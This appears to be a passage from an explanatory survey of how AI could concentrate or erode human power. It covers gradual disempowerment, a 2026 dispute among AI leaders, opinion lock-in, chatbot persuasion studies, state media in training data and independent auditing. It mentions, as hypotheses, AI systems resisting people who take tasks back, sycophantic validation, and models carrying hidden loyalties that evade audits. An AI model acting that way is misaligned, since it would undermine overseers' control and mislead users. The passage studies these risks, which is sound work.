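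Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Models from both companies argued for policy positions that the researchers had assigned. This didn't break the rules, since neither company bans ordinary advocacy, but it shows how much political advocacy these models will do for whoever writes the prompt.

### Institutions that need people less

People could also lose influence without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but also have influence simply because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60% for over a century. If AI takes over most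 of the work, people's wages, spending and leverage over the state all shrink.

If a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers and a tenth of them go on strike, its revenue falls by 8%. If workers provide only 10% of revenue, the same strike cuts revenue by only 1%, and the government can ignore the strikers much more easily.

Competition would keep the process going, because firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. Companies that profit from automation could also spend their profits on lobbying and influencing public opinion, which would make protective laws less likely. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay fairly rich but make a shrinking share of economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and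 raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose influence to AI systems without any coordinated power-seeking. Even a modest, helpful office assistant contributes to this, because people hand it work when it is good and cheap. Systems that valued control could make the loss harder to reverse by resisting people who tried to take a task back.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions about progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead bring to power a government that restricts automation. People can also vote and own shares without working. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although oil made the state less dependent on taxing its workers. This is some evidence that established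 institutions can survive such a change, but oil never replaced most of Norway's workforce.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the Axios report that set off the dispute. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to believe that people will and should safely cede authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected the idea of transferring control of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called earlier that month for human authority to be protected. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the portrayal and said the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

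Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. He said critics had confused letting AI do complex tasks with letting it govern people. He supports automating tasks such as driving and drug design, with exceptions and delays where the risks are high. He wants political decisions to stay with legitimate democratic processes, even if centralised decisions would be faster or more efficient. He dismissed some of his rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they keep releasing products that automate more work. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на Anthropic*, a Bulgarian report, adds that he disapproves of some Claude users relying on it for even the simplest decisions.

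Amodei, Altman and Wang all say publicly that people should keep authority over society, so their positions are closer than the quarrel makes them seem. All three also have commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

Amodei's distinction is sensible but hardest to apply in the cases that worry Kulveit and colleagues. A welfare office might have an AI system check claims, recommend which ones to refuse and draft the letters. Each step is a task, but an official who signs off 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so in practice the system decides. To have authority over such decisions, people therefore need the time and knowledge to disagree as well as the formal right.

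### When users and models learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop between users and models. A model learns people's beliefs and repeats them, which makes people more confident, and the next version learns from these more confident people. Users take the model's agreement as independent support, although it partly reflects their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

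In the mathematical version, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every user makes a noisy private measurement and also hears the system's estimate, which draws on what all the users believe. The system gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the system's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much as one's own. Lock-in occurs if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

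The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on each pass through the loop. If it is 1.1, a hundred passes multiply the initial confidence by almost 14,000. Private measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence. If the factor is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right number. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

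This condition looks very easy to meet with hundreds of millions of users, but only if the weight the system gives each user stays the same as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. If a system gave its users a total weight of 1, and users gave the system half the weight they gave themselves, the product would be 0.5 for any number of users. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. It rules out reaching exactly the right number, but the early errors of many independent users could largely cancel out. For moral and political values, there may be no right number, in which case the concern is a loss of variety.

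Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions expressed in words. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano different views on questions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted an authority that had combined everyone's views, then revised their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Convergence is unsurprising, since the agents were copies of one model with instructions on how much to trust the authority. The drift towards extremes is more interesting, though people might not behave the same way.

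To test for the loop in real conversations, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. After removing suspected automated use, they extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two random concepts are in this tree, and runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated. If the loop exists, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a version of the model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

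For concepts related to morality, politics and religion, the trend did so at all three updates they could test. Other results were mixed:

- Over the whole year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.
- Among the most active 1% of users, all six diversity measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

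Qiu and colleagues rightly call this early-stage evidence. It covers only three updates, and other things may have changed at the same time. Users' messages are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, since someone who starts using a chatbot only for tax questions still has views on religion.

This loop could give the developers more influence over opinion even if nobody in it wants power. Wu and Piper found that models' morals were less varied than people's and emphasised power less, so the loop could even make power values less common in the process.

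Personalised chatbots might produce many small echo chambers instead of one large one. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a study of 160 American ChatGPT users just before the midterm elections. With the memory feature on, answers to election questions moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Flattery may matter more, since *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots validate users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do.

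### How far chatbots change minds

Control over a chatbot is worth more if the chatbot can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat. The 2026 study of expert persuaders used the same kind of scale and also measured donations to charity. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions.

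Other researchers tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen* is the source for the effects on voters below, and Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) is the source for how long the American effect lasted.

| What the chatbot tried to change | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Views on British issues, 2025 study | 9 to 12 points for leading models | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
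| Views on British issues, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after a median of 10 months |
| Trump supporters' view of Harris, 2024 | 3.9 points | About a third left after a month |
| Voters' views in Canada and Poland, 2025 | About 10 points | – |
| Signing a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | – |
| Giving a £1 bonus to charity | 21.3 pence more | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

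In one study, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provided. When it was limited to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change what they do. In the petition study, the versions of the chatbot that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised.

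How long the effects last probably matters more than how large they are at first. A median of 10 months after a single conversation, only about a seventh of the change in opinion remained. But people who consult a chatbot every day might receive the same nudge hundreds of times, and whether such effects add up is unknown. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that one conversation reduced polarisation only temporarily. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is more relevant to values, and found that shifts in moral judgements persisted for two weeks. However, it had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant without two outliers.

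Reaching people is also harder outside a paid study. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a firm that sent over 3 million texts for American campaigns in 2026, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%. Even if each conversation moved the voter by 12.9 points, the average effect on everyone who received a text would be 0.15 points.

General-purpose chatbots don't have this problem, because users come to them. In a Yale study of about 2,500 weekly chatbot users before the midterms, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. But in the memory study, ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so whether it recommends a candidate evidently depends on how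 the conversation goes. Such use is still limited among Americans as a whole. CITP Blog cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question.

### Governments in the training data

A government can influence chatbots without owning one. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models political questions about each country in that language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answer was more often the one that favoured the government. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the comparison with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries.

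A correlation between countries could have other causes, so the team traced the mechanism in China. In an open collection of Chinese training text, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and general web text had weaker effects. This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model, but companies train commercial models differently. The comparisons also don't show how much more favourable the answers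 were.

Chatbots that cite news sources may add to the effect. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems answering in a country's own language cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. The gap arose because the systems cited commercial outlets at 0.61 times their share of traffic, not because they cited state media more than its traffic would predict. Paywalls may be part of the reason, since Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often don't have them.

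Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional, but their results give governments a reason to pursue it. Models can show this slant without being attached to authority themselves. Because the slant varies by language, a values questionnaire in English could miss it.

### Competition, open models and safeguards

Competition offers some protection, because users can switch if one company biases its chatbot too obviously, and political opponents can both use AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every user has equal access, suppliers could still gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Competition also helps little when rival companies train their models on the same web text, as the results on press freedom suggest.

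Open models make it harder for a few companies to monopolise persuasion. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. At each turn, they had it write at least 12 replies and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small charity, a fraudster or a covert propaganda campaign could all benefit. Anyone can also retrain an open model to remove its rules about power. Open models would offer less protection against a coup if the plotters' advantage came from a stronger, unreleased system.

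Users may resist an AI system's influence if they suspect it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Some first received information suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which made it less persuasive. This defence works only against bias that people know of or suspect, so it would not protect them from a system with a secret loyalty.

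Outside control could help where users cannot protect themselves, but it creates a new position of power. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that Amodei said in 2025 he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI. A single regulator with authority over every model would leave those decisions to even fewer people, and anyone who captured it could bias all the models at once.

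Several independent auditors with the right to inspect models, but not to change them, would be safer. If three such auditors each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one found it. If all three used the same AI model for their checks, that chance could fall towards 50%, and the model's owner would be well placed to hide a loyalty of its own.
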